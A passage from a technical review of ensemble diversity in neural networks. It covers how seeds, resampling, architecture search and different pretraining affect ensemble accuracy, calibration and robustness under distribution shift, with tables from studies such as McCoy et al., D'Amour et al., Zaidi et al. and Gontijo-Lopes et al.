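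BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence on CIFAR-10 was 0.002, compared with 0.037 for the deep ensemble. Zamyatin and colleagues also trained small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. BatchEnsemble members made almost identical predictions, while independently trained members often disagreed. Separate training runs seem necessary for useful diversity, at least at this scale. The original BatchEnsemble experiments, which reported better results, used larger networks and trained them for much longer.

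### Seeds that match on the test set and split on shifted data

The clearest case of runs with different seeds diverging under shift comes from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI, a standard dataset for the task. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples.

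The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This works well on MNLI but fails on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the accuracy on five sentence types where this shortcut gives the wrong answer and guessing would score 50%.

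| Sentence type | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the loss has many minima that fit the training data equally well, so the starting weights and the order of examples decide which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later support for this from Juneja and colleagues' analysis of the same 100 models, which found that models relying on word overlap and models using syntax lay in separate basins of the loss. Sorting the models by basin gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by HANS score.

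D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, replicated the HANS result and found that the pretraining seed also matters. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on in-distribution data. The training data and the usual test set then give no reason to prefer the predictor that will also work under distribution shift.

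Their image experiments show the same pattern on a smaller scale. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds and tested the networks on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and on ObjectNet, a set of crowdsourced photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test data | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
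| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The effect of the seed depends heavily on the type of shift: the spread is large for pixelation and small for brightness and ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues found that even the small spread on ObjectNet was significantly larger than expected if errors fell at random among the networks (p = 0.002), while the spread on ImageNet was not (p = 0.20). Accuracy on ImageNet was at best weakly related to accuracy on the shifted sets, so a researcher could not have used it to pick the robust seeds. Pairs of networks also predicted different classes on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of ImageNet images, although the error rate was also three times as high on ObjectNet.

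Seeds can also affect calibration under a natural shift. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a pretrained network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and images from one type of camera were held out. AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, varied more between copies on the unseen camera than on the standard test set. The unseen camera had only 287 images, but a test that allowed for the small sample found that so large a difference was unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration curves on every familiar camera but clearly different curves on the new one.

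*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) makes a group of predictors from one trained network by randomly altering a hidden layer and then refitting the next layer so that outputs on familiar data barely change. The predictors still tend to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, though Quint notes that a shift need not raise disagreement. They do not come from separate seeds, but the experiment supports the idea that familiar data only partly determine a network's behaviour on other inputs.

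Averaging the members of a deep ensemble protects against deploying a single poor seed, but the average tends to follow the majority. On the sentences with subject and object swapped, the mean accuracy was 19%, so most of the BERT models gave the wrong answer on most examples. A vote among all 100 would probably have done worse than the average model and far worse than the best one. The competence condition, under which a vote is never worse than its average member, is hard to satisfy when most members share a shortcut.

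### How the gain flattens as members are added

For the Brier score, one can work out exactly how the expected gain depends on the number of members. Let $\mu(x)$ be the average prediction over all possible seeds for an image $x$, and let $V(x)$ be the variance of a single network's prediction around that average, summed over the classes. If $M$ members have independently chosen seeds, averaging them divides the variance by $M$, so the expected Brier score on the image is

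$$\mathbb E\,\lVert \bar f - \mathbf 1_y\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu - \mathbf 1_y\rVert^2 + \frac{V}{M}.$$

The first term is the score of an infinitely large ensemble. A single network's expected score is higher by $V$, and an ensemble of $M$ members removes the fraction $1 - 1/M$ of that excess. For example, if a single network's expected score is 0.100 and an infinite ensemble would score 0.070, $V$ is 0.030.

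| Members | Expected Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.085 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.080 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.076 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.073 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.0715 | 95% |

Adding a second network gives half of the total possible gain from more seeds. Going from five members to ten doubles the computation and adds a tenth of that gain. The shares in the last column are the same on any test set because the formula holds for each image separately. A shift can change only the size of $V$ and of the floor. The formula isn't exact for NLL or accuracy, but experiments show that those gains flatten similarly. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Fort and colleagues for diminishing returns beyond five members, and Zamyatin and colleagues cite Ovadia and colleagues for the same number.

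The leftover variance $V/M$ also means that two small ensembles from the same training procedure can give different answers for the same input. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that this happens mainly to inputs near the boundary between two classes, even when every member is nearly optimal. They studied ensembles of fine-tuned language models that decide which predictions to send to a human expert for review. Fairly small ensembles came close to the decisions of the full collection of equally good models. Adding many more members therefore mainly improved stability, which can be worthwhile when individual decisions matter.

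### Errors that every seed shares

No number of extra seeds lowers the first term of the formula. All members learned from the same sample of images with the same labelling mistakes, and their common architecture and settings make some patterns easier to learn than others. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) makes the same point for regression, where a network predicts a number. It splits a member's error into an optimisation part, which varies with the seed, and a part that comes from the noise in the training data. The variance of the ensemble's average is then

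$$\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{optimisation}}}{M}.$$

The data term does not shrink with $M$, because every member fitted the same noisy examples.

The 100 BERT models shared many of their errors. On average, two of them agreed on 93.1% of the 9,815 MNLI examples, although each got about 16% wrong, so their normalised disagreement was about 0.43. By Theisen and colleagues' upper limit, a vote could remove at most about 43% of the errors, leaving an error rate of at least about 9%. All 100 models got the same 526 examples (5.4%) wrong. A vote must get all of these wrong too, and averaging probabilities could correct one only if members favoured different wrong labels. Some of the 526 appear to be mislabelled, and others require counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is.

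Shared errors also persist under shift. No BERT model scored more than 4% on the passive sentences in HANS, so no ensemble of them would have handled these sentences. On the other four sentence types in the table, some models learned at least part of the right rule. McCoy and colleagues suggest making models generalise more consistently by giving them a stronger built-in preference for the right kind of rule, or by using training data that cover more linguistic constructions. Both approaches change what all the members have in common, which changing the seed does not.

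### Training members on resampled data

If members make the same errors because they share training data, one remedy is to give each member its own version of the data. The bootstrap does this by drawing $N$ examples at random, with replacement, from a training set of $N$, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a sample misses a given example is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, or about 0.37 for large $N$, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

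Bootstrapping is popular for decision trees, classifiers that sort examples by a series of yes-or-no questions. The usual way of growing a tree is close to deterministic, so trees grown on the same data would be nearly identical, and resampling is an easy way to make them differ. Neural networks already differ because of their seeds, and resampling leaves each one with fewer distinct examples. This tends to make the networks worse, and the added diversity has to make up for that. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave this loss of data as a reason the bootstrap can hurt performance, and mentioned an independent finding that training on the full set with random starting weights was better.

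The lost data do not seem to be the whole explanation. *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples each member saw, and bootstrapped ensembles still had no advantage over simpler baselines.

A likely reason is that the seed already produces most of the variation that resampling could add. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) tested this by training a full set of seeds on each of several altered versions of the training data. Each version gave the examples random weights rather than dropping some, so every network saw all of them. The paper measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which splits exactly into a part due to the reweighted data and a part due to the seed. Across a range of classification tasks, the seed accounted for the larger part.

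Their result only partly explains why the bootstrap fails, because it concerns how much the members disagree, which is only half of what determines the ensemble's loss. The bootstrap also fails because resampling cannot add examples that the training set lacks. If a training set contains almost no sentences that defeat the word-overlap shortcut, its bootstrap samples will also contain almost none, and members trained on them are likely to learn the shortcut.

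Resampling may still be useful for estimating uncertainty. The method in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* trains an ordinary deep ensemble on the full data and uses it for the predictions, so the accuracy is unchanged. It then repeats a small part of each member's training on new data to estimate the variance that is missed when all members share a training set.

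## Members that differ in architecture

Since some errors persist across every seed of one architecture, members with different architectures may share fewer errors, though some of them may be weaker. The architectures can be a few well-known designs picked by hand or designs picked by an automated search. The most detailed evidence on shifted data comes from Zaidi and colleagues, who use an automated search method they call neural ensemble search.

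### Cell-based search spaces

An architecture search chooses from a defined set of candidates, called a search space. In a cell-based search space, all candidates share the same overall plan and differ only in the cell, a small building block that the network repeats. A cell is a graph in which each node holds an intermediate version of the image, and each edge applies one operation, such as a convolution, to the node where it starts.

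Zaidi and colleagues used two such spaces. The larger one comes from DARTS, a search algorithm published in 2019. Its networks stack normal cells, which keep the image's resolution, and reduction cells, which lower it. Each cell takes input from the two cells before it and has four intermediate nodes. Each of these nodes sums the results of two edges from earlier nodes, and each edge applies one of seven operations (four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, or no change).

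In a cell, the first intermediate node must use both inputs, the second can take any two of three earlier nodes, the third any two of four, and the fourth any two of five. This gives $1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10 = 180$ ways to wire a cell. Each of the eight edges can use any of seven operations, so there are $180 \times 7^8$, or about $10^9$, possible cells. A network needs one cell of each type, which makes about $10^{18}$ architectures.

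The smaller space, NAS-Bench-201, has a single type of cell with six edges and five options for each, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ architectures. NAS-Bench-201 reports results for every architecture, each trained with three different seeds, so a researcher can look up the best one in the whole space instead of estimating it.

### Building a pool and choosing members from it

Write $f_{\theta,\alpha}$ for a network with architecture $\alpha$ and weights $\theta$. The search looks for the $M$ architectures whose average has the lowest loss on validation data:

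$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M}\ \mathcal L\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_{\theta_m,\alpha_m},\ \mathcal D_{\text{val}}\Big),$$

where each $\theta_m$ comes from training architecture $\alpha_m$ by itself on the training set. Nobody can solve this directly, because five members from the DARTS space already allow about $10^{90}$ combinations. Zaidi and colleagues instead train a pool of a few hundred networks and apply greedy selection to it, adding at each step the network that most lowers the ensemble's validation loss. No network can enter twice.

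They build the pool in one of two ways. Random search draws architectures at random and trains each one. Regularised evolution directs the same number of training runs towards promising regions of the space:

1. Train 50 architectures drawn at random. These form the starting population.
2. Use greedy selection to find the ten networks in the population that work best together.
3. Pick one of the ten at random and copy its architecture with a small mutation, such as a different operation on one edge or a different starting node for it.
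4. Train the copy, add it to the population and remove the oldest network.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the training budget runs out.

The pool consists of every network trained during the search, including those no longer in the population. Ordinary regularised evolution picks the network with the lowest individual loss as the parent. In this method, a mediocre network can become a parent if its errors complement those of the others.

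Greedy selection did as well as or better than every alternative that Zaidi and colleagues tried, including learning a weight for each member. The learned weights came out nearly equal. Adding a bonus for diversity during selection helped slightly with the random-search pool and hurt with the evolved pool. Cutting the number of validation images to a tenth left the test loss almost unchanged.

### Predictions cluster by architecture

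Zaidi and colleagues trained five architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, with 20 seeds each, to see whether architecture separates networks more than the seed does. They mapped the 100 networks' test predictions with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep similar items close together. The 20 networks of each architecture formed their own cluster.

A second map covered five parent architectures and 20 single mutations of each. Each parent and its mutants again formed one cluster and had similar accuracy. A single mutation therefore adds little diversity, so an evolved pool needs many generations or a varied starting population to contain members that differ a lot.

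A map cannot show whether the differences are useful. In ensembles of 30, normalised disagreement was 0.946 for architectures chosen by random search and 0.767 for a deep ensemble. The figures below, for ensembles of ten, are more mixed. They include three deep ensembles, each using a single architecture: the best one from a random search, AmoebaNet (from an earlier evolutionary search) and the one the DARTS algorithm found.

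| | Seeds of random-search architecture | Seeds of AmoebaNet | Seeds of DARTS | Varied, random search | Varied, evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Normalised disagreement | 0.823 | 0.947 | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.943 |
| Oracle NLL | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| Average member NLL | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.493 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| Normalised disagreement | 0.831 | 0.946 | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
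| Oracle NLL | 0.635 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.498 | 0.487 |
| Average member NLL | 1.405 | 1.552 | 1.491 | 1.467 | 1.487 |
| **Tiny ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Normalised disagreement | 0.742 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.768 |
| Oracle NLL | 0.956 | 0.987 | 1.009 | 0.929 | 0.910 |
| Average member NLL | 1.743 | 1.764 | 1.813 | 1.755 | 1.728 |

The ensembles with varied architectures have the lowest oracle NLL on all three datasets. On the CIFAR sets, though, ten AmoebaNets trained from different seeds disagree as much as ten networks with different architectures, after adjusting for error rate. The diversity gained by varying the seed evidently depends on the architecture.

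Zaidi and colleagues interpret the figures as showing that a deep ensemble has strong members but gives up diversity. This fits the random-search architecture on the CIFAR sets, whose members have the lowest average NLL and by far the lowest disagreement. AmoebaNet and DARTS are exceptions, since their members are weaker on average than the varied ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the evolved ensemble has both the strongest members and the lowest oracle NLL.

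The trade-off is clearer on NAS-Bench-201, where the deep ensemble can use the architecture with the lowest validation loss of all 15,625. On ImageNet-16-120, a set of 16 by 16 pixel images in 120 classes, the deep ensemble's members were much stronger on average than those of the varied ensembles, but its error was higher, at 49.9% against 48.1% for random search and 47.9% for evolution. Its error was also about 3 points higher on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it was lower, at 7.2% against 7.7% for random search and 7.6% for evolution.

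### Architecture compared with hyperparameters, depth and width

Zaidi and colleagues also compared five ten-member ensembles with different sources of diversity. The deep ensemble repeats the DARTS architecture with different seeds. The second keeps that architecture but draws its members from a pool with random learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) and weight penalties (how strongly training discourages large weights). The third keeps the DARTS cell and varies only the number of layers (5, 8 or 11) and the starting number of channels (12 to 20). The last two vary the cell. The table gives classification errors.

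| What varies | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, severity 5 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 8.2% | 43.3% | 28.8% | 68.4% |
| Hyperparameters | 8.1% | 40.8% | 28.1% | 67.2% |
| Depth and width | 8.0% | 42.1% | 28.8% | 67.9% |
| Cell, random search | 8.0% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 61.3% |
| Cell, evolution | 7.7% | 34.9% | 28.4% | 60.7% |

On clean images the five ensembles are within 0.7 points of one another, and on CIFAR-100 the one with varied hyperparameters is best. Under severe corruption, varying the cell lowers the error by 5 to 8 points compared with the deep ensemble, varying the hyperparameters by 1 to 2.5 points, and varying depth and width by about 1. The type of architectural change therefore matters. A network with more layers of the same cell seems to generalise to corrupted images much as the original does.

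These are single figures without error bars. Evolution beats random search by 3.2 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 here, but by only 0.6 points in another set of experiments that Zaidi and colleagues repeated at least five times with slightly different settings. The gap between varying the cell and varying nothing is larger than such noise, but the gap between the two searches is too small to rank them reliably.

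This comparison used a learning rate and weight penalty tuned for each dataset instead of the DARTS defaults. On clean CIFAR-10, tuning reduced the deep ensemble's error from 10.0% to 8.2%, a larger reduction than any source of diversity gave. At corruption severity 5, the error was 42.9% before tuning and 43.3% after, so hyperparameters that were better for in-distribution data did not help the ensemble there.

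### How much of the gain comes from the validation images

The ensembles in that table were not all built with the same information. Zaidi and colleagues trained every network on clean images, but for the tests on shifted data they ran greedy selection on corrupted validation images. They corrupted each validation image with speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter or a change in colour saturation, and each test image with one of the 15 standard corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. No corruption appears in both lists, but seven of the 15 test corruptions are kinds of noise or blur, so an ensemble that does well on the validation images has an advantage on those seven.

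They also repeated the selection at each severity, so the ensemble tested at severity 5 was selected on validation images at severity 5. The DARTS deep ensemble was not selected this way, because its architecture came from the literature. The ensembles with varied hyperparameters and with varied depth and width were, so they are a fairer comparison for the varied cells. At severity 5, random search over cells was still better than varying hyperparameters, by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points on CIFAR-100.

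Another set of baselines gives a rough estimate of how much the corrupted images contribute. On NAS-Bench-201, the best single architecture is the one with the lowest clean validation loss. Zaidi and colleagues chose the random-search architecture by its loss on corrupted validation images. They state this only for the DARTS space, but presumably did the same on NAS-Bench-201. Ensembles have three members on NAS-Bench-201 and ten on the DARTS space. All errors are at severity 5.

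| Search space and dataset | One architecture, chosen without corrupted images | One architecture, chosen on corrupted images | Varied architectures, chosen on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | 46.3% | 37.1% | 32.5% |
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 69.9% | 64.5% | 59.7% |
| DARTS, CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 41.1% | 38.0% |
| DARTS, CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| DARTS, Tiny ImageNet | 71.6% | 70.5% | 69.9% |

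In the first row, choosing one architecture on corrupted images achieves 9.2 of the 13.8 points of total improvement, or two-thirds. Across the five rows, this share ranges from a little over a third to slightly more than two-thirds. Varying the architecture then adds between 0.6 and 4.8 points. In the fourth row, the 95% interval for the middle figure is ±3.2 points, so the gain from varying the architecture there could be noise.

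The split is less clear-cut at severity 3. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, the architecture chosen on corrupted images had an error of 28.3%, compared with 27.1% for the architecture with the best clean validation loss and 22.0% for the varied ensemble. Choosing a single robust architecture explains none of the ensemble's gain in that case.

Even the last step includes some selection, because greedy selection picked individual trained networks by their loss on corrupted images, while the deep ensembles used unselected seeds. Zaidi and colleagues therefore also built deep ensembles by training a large pool of seeds of one architecture and running greedy selection on it. On Tiny ImageNet, selecting among seeds improved the deep ensembles, but both searches still did better when every method trained the same total number of networks. The result was similar on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet at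 severity 5.

This control shows that selection among trained networks is not the whole explanation, but it does not show why selection works better on a pool of varied architectures. In the CIFAR-10 corruption experiments, a network's loss depended more on its architecture than on its seed. A pool of varied architectures therefore contains some unusually robust networks, which greedy selection can find if it uses corrupted images. Some of the remaining gain may come from the robustness of these networks rather than from differences between their errors.

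In step 2, the standard evolutionary search uses clean or corrupted validation images at random. A variant designed to test how much the corrupted images matter at this step evolved its population on clean images alone and used corrupted images only to select the final members. On shifted data, its loss and error were higher than those of either standard search but lower than those of the deep ensembles. Without shift, it was slightly better at an ensemble size of 30.

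The variant still used corrupted images at the end, so it doesn't show what happens when none are available. The same is true of all the results for searched ensembles on shifted data. Most users know only roughly what kind of shift to expect and cannot match its severity.

The searched ensembles were usually better calibrated too. Zaidi and colleagues report an ECE up to 40% lower than the baselines' on CIFAR-10, and similar or better values at most severities elsewhere. The same caution about corrupted validation images applies. They also found that averaging members' probabilities gave better NLL and ECE than averaging their logits, with about the same classification error.

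The networks from the DARTS space were small, with eight cells and 16 starting channels (36 for Tiny ImageNet), and those for the CIFAR sets were trained without data augmentation. Augmentation might make a single architecture more robust, so that mixing architectures would help less. Tiny ImageNet, the only shifted benchmark where the networks were trained with standard augmentation, also has the smallest gains in the table above, although it differs from CIFAR in other ways. Larger networks of about 3 million parameters were better than the baselines or competitive with them, but those results had no error bars. All the shifts were synthetic corruptions.

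### Later work on architecture search

Hamid, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Quadrature for Neural Ensemble Search*, object that a shifted validation set is unrealistic, and they shift only the test set in their experiments. They treat an ensemble as an estimate of an average over all architectures, weighted towards those that explain the data well. They use a statistical model to predict how well untried architectures would do, and train those whose predicted performance is both promising and uncertain. After training, they fit a weight for each network on validation data, keep the networks with the largest weights, and give each discarded network's weight to the members it most resembles.

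They compared this method with the evolutionary search of Zaidi and colleagues on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ensembles of ten on CIFAR-100 at severity 3, the new method had 49.6% accuracy and 16.3% ECE, while the evolutionary search had 49.3% and 22.7%. At severity 1, the new method was similarly ahead on calibration, with about the same accuracy.

This comparison includes no deep ensemble, so it cannot show whether different architectures beat different seeds when no shifted validation data are available. Its candidates also share weights because they are subnetworks of one large trained network. Increasing the ensemble from three members to ten raised the evolutionary search's accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Sharing weights probably left the members too similar, as it did for the BatchEnsemble members that Zamyatin and colleagues studied.

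Hamid and colleagues also found that varying the architectures gained little without selection. On clean ImageNet-16-120, an ensemble of ten architectures drawn at random from NAS-Bench-201 was 45.1% accurate, against 45.9% for the single architecture with the best validation loss. Its ECE was 15.9%, against 6.2% for the single network. An ensemble of ten members chosen by evolutionary search was 54.5% accurate. The random ensemble was probably badly underconfident because it averaged weak and dissimilar members.

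Search takes a lot of compute because it trains hundreds of networks. *Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead trains one large network, called a supernet, that contains all the candidates. Each training step picks one candidate at random and updates only its part of the weights. The method then uses these inherited weights to estimate how each candidate would perform, and the estimates define a probability distribution that favours the better architectures. It samples several ensembles from this distribution and keeps the one with the lowest estimated validation loss. *SQUAD* (2026), a paper on ensembles of networks that can stop computing early, describes one force in the sampling that pulls candidates towards accurate architectures and another that pushes them apart.

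With stronger training, the deep ensemble was hard to beat on clean data. Shu and colleagues report these errors on CIFAR-100 for ensembles of three. The last column is calculated from the two error columns.

| Ensemble | Average member error | Pairwise disagreement | Ensemble error | Share of member error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds of DARTS | 16.18% | 12.45% | 14.56% | 10.0% |
| Varied, random search | 17.20% | 14.14% | 15.24% | 11.4% |
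| Varied, plain sampling from the distribution | 16.70% | 13.84% | 14.70% | 12.0% |
| Varied, sampling with a diversity term | 16.50% | 13.16% | 14.55% | 11.8% |

Members of every ensemble of varied architectures disagreed with each other more than members of the deep ensemble did, and combining them removed a larger share of their error. They were also weaker individually, which almost cancelled this gain. The deep ensemble beat random search, which used a pool of only 50 networks here, and tied with the best sampling method. On CIFAR-10 the DARTS deep ensemble had an error of 2.42%, while Zaidi and colleagues report 10.0% for ten seeds of the same architecture under their lighter training. The advantage of varied architectures on clean data may therefore depend on how well the networks are trained.

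The clean results do not show whether it persists on corrupted images under the stronger training. Shu and colleagues did run adversarial attacks on one member and then had the whole ensemble classify the distorted images. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of such attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.7% for the DARTS deep ensemble and 57.2% for sampling with a diversity term. The attacked member alone scored 30.0% and 37.6% respectively, so much of the difference came from architectures that were individually more robust.

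The method has worked less well for other researchers. Hamid and colleagues replaced the supernet with looked-up results in their own version, and on CIFAR-100 its ensembles of three were less accurate (66.2%) than the best single architecture (69.1%). Zaidi and colleagues tried a simpler scheme based on shared weights, and it did worse than training the networks in the pool separately. They attribute this to the poor match between an architecture's performance with shared weights and its performance when trained alone.

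An ensemble can also vary architecture and hyperparameters together. *AutoDEUQ* (Egele, Lusch and colleagues, 2021) evolves the architecture, tunes settings such as the learning rate with a separate optimiser, and then greedily selects five members from 500 trained networks. The task is regression, and each network also predicts its own uncertainty. In a toy example with a wide gap between two ranges of training points, varying both architecture and hyperparameters made the members disagree more inside the gap, as they should where there are no data. Varying only one gave poor uncertainty estimates there, and varying only the seeds gave little disagreement.

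Egele and colleagues' method had a better NLL than deep ensembles on eight of ten regression datasets, which range from 308 to about 515,000 examples. They took the deep ensembles' scores from the 2017 paper instead of tuning an architecture for them on each dataset, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better members from that of more varied ones. Neither the toy example nor the datasets involve images or a distribution-shift benchmark. *Quantifying uncertainty for deep learning based forecasting and flow-reconstruction* (2023) applies the same method to scientific problems, with members that perform about equally well.

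### Convolutional networks combined with transformers

Two cells from the same search space are both convolutional. A vision transformer works quite differently, so combining one with convolutional networks might give more diversity. Two medical-imaging papers from November 2026 test such mixtures on new images of the same kind as the training data.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compares six models that classify brain tumours in MRI scans, including convolutional networks and transformers, some with different pretraining. The models agreed with each other on 95.4% to 97.8% of images, and all six were wrong on the same 52 images, or 3.25% of the test set. Even a rule that always picked a correct model when there was one would have been only 96.75% accurate. The simple average was 95.44% accurate, and no ensemble with weights fitted on validation data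 was significantly more accurate than the best single model. The simple average had the best calibration, with an ECE of 1.9%.

Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, found a small gain from ensembling on chest X-rays. They trained two convolutional networks, two transformers and a hybrid on the same images, all starting from ImageNet weights, and measured the AUC averaged over 14 findings. The ensemble average scored 0.814, and the best member, a convolutional DenseNet121, scored 0.808. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.003 to 0.009. One transformer failed to train properly and scored only 0.705, but stayed in the ensemble because the plan was fixed in advance. When they changed the training settings so that all five trained stably, the ensemble average scored 0.817 and the best member 0.805.

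Three earlier studies that Seelaboyina and Khan review found gains of about 0.01 from similar mixtures. That is a modest improvement for running several networks, and an ensemble whose members differ only in seed might achieve part of it. Seelaboyina and Khan trained most of their networks only once and have no deep ensemble of DenseNet121 for comparison. DenseNet121's score varied by 0.004 across three seeds.

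Calibration depended more on the training loss than on the mix of networks. The first training recipe gave extra weight to rare findings, which distorted the probabilities, and the plain average had an ECE of 39.7%. Recalibrating each network on validation data before averaging reduced the ECE to 1.3%. The five-network ensemble also scored lower than a much smaller transformer pretrained on chest X-rays, which reached 0.828 under its own training recipe.

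## Members built on different pretraining and different backbones

Members with different backbones should share fewer errors than members that differ only in architecture, because the backbones also differ in training data and often in training objective. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues provide the broadest measurements of this.

### Error inconsistency across 82 models

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 models with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Of these, 51 differ from it in hyperparameters, 17 in architecture, 2 in training objective and 12 in training data. They also retrained the ResNet-50 from a new seed. For the main comparison they kept only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that neither model in a pair was much more accurate than the other, and they temperature-scaled each model. Only two models with a different objective and four with different data fall in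 this range, so there is the least evidence about the models that differ most from the ResNet-50.

Error inconsistency, the share of images that only one of the two models gets right, was 8.5% when the models differed in random seed, up to 11.3% when they differed in hyperparameters, 10.3% to 14.7% when they differed in architecture, and 12.5% to 23.0% when they differed in training data. The conversion rate is the share of these inconsistent images that the ensemble gets right, which happens when the correct model is confident enough to outweigh the other in the average.

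Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracies of the two members, $e$ their error inconsistency, $b$ the share of images that both get right, and $c$ the conversion rate. If both members rank the true class highest, so does their average. If both are wrong, the average is rarely right. The pair's accuracy is therefore roughly

$$a_{\text{pair}} \approx b + c\,e.$$

Adding the two accuracies counts each image that both get right twice and each inconsistent image once, so $a_1 + a_2 = 2b + e$. Substituting for $b$ gives

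$$a_{\text{pair}} \approx \frac{a_1+a_2}{2} + \big(c-\tfrac12\big)\,e.$$

A pair is more accurate than its average member only if it converts more than half of the inconsistent images. It is more accurate than its better member only if $(c-\tfrac12)e$ exceeds half the gap between the two members' accuracies.

The table shows the ResNet-50, which is 76.5% accurate, paired with eight models. The last two columns follow from the others by the formula.

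| Paired with | What differs | Accuracy | Error inconsistency | Pair accuracy | Both right | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.3% | 72.1% | 61% |
| ResNet-50, high learning rate, low weight decay | Hyperparameters | 75.7% | 10.1% | 77.5% | 71.1% | 64% |
| Inception-V3 | Architecture | 77.9% | 12.6% | 79.7% | 70.9% | 70% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.4% | 69.7% | 68% |
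| ViT-S/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Data, architecture | 77.9% | 12.5% | 79.7% | 70.9% | 70% |
| CLIP-S, classifier fitted on ImageNet | Data, objective | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.4% | 67.7% | 76% |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Data, objective | 76.6% | 21.4% | 83.2% | 65.8% | 81% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Data, objective | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.4% | 64.5% | 82% |

ALIGN is a contrastive model like CLIP, trained on a different large set of images and captions. A zero-shot classifier matches an image to written descriptions of the classes, without training on ImageNet labels.

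The ResNet-50 and ALIGN together reach 83.4%, nearly 7 points more than the ResNet-50 alone, while a second ResNet-50 adds less than 1 point. The ALIGN pair makes more inconsistent errors, but most of its advantage comes from resolving those images correctly more often. At the 61% conversion rate of the two ResNet-50s, it would have reached only about 78.6%.

The conversion rates in the table are a few hundredths too high, because averaging also corrects some images that both members get wrong. In the most different pair for which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues counted such images, averaging corrected 355 of 5,192.

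Changing only the objective (SimCLR) or training on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset that includes the standard ImageNet images, produced about as much inconsistency as changing the architecture. Models with both a new objective and new data had the highest inconsistency. Among those, the two zero-shot models were well above the CLIP model whose classifier was fitted on ImageNet labels. Some of that gap may come from the zero-shot models never having learned ImageNet's labelling conventions, although the CLIP models also differ in size.

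### Why different training helps the right member win

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attribute the rising conversion rate to specialisation. They compared the two members' confidences on every inconsistent image. In a pair of ResNet-50s with different seeds, neither network was noticeably more confident on the images that it alone got right. In the pair with CLIP-S, each model was clearly more confident on those images. A plain average can therefore favour the correct member even when we don't know in advance which one it is.

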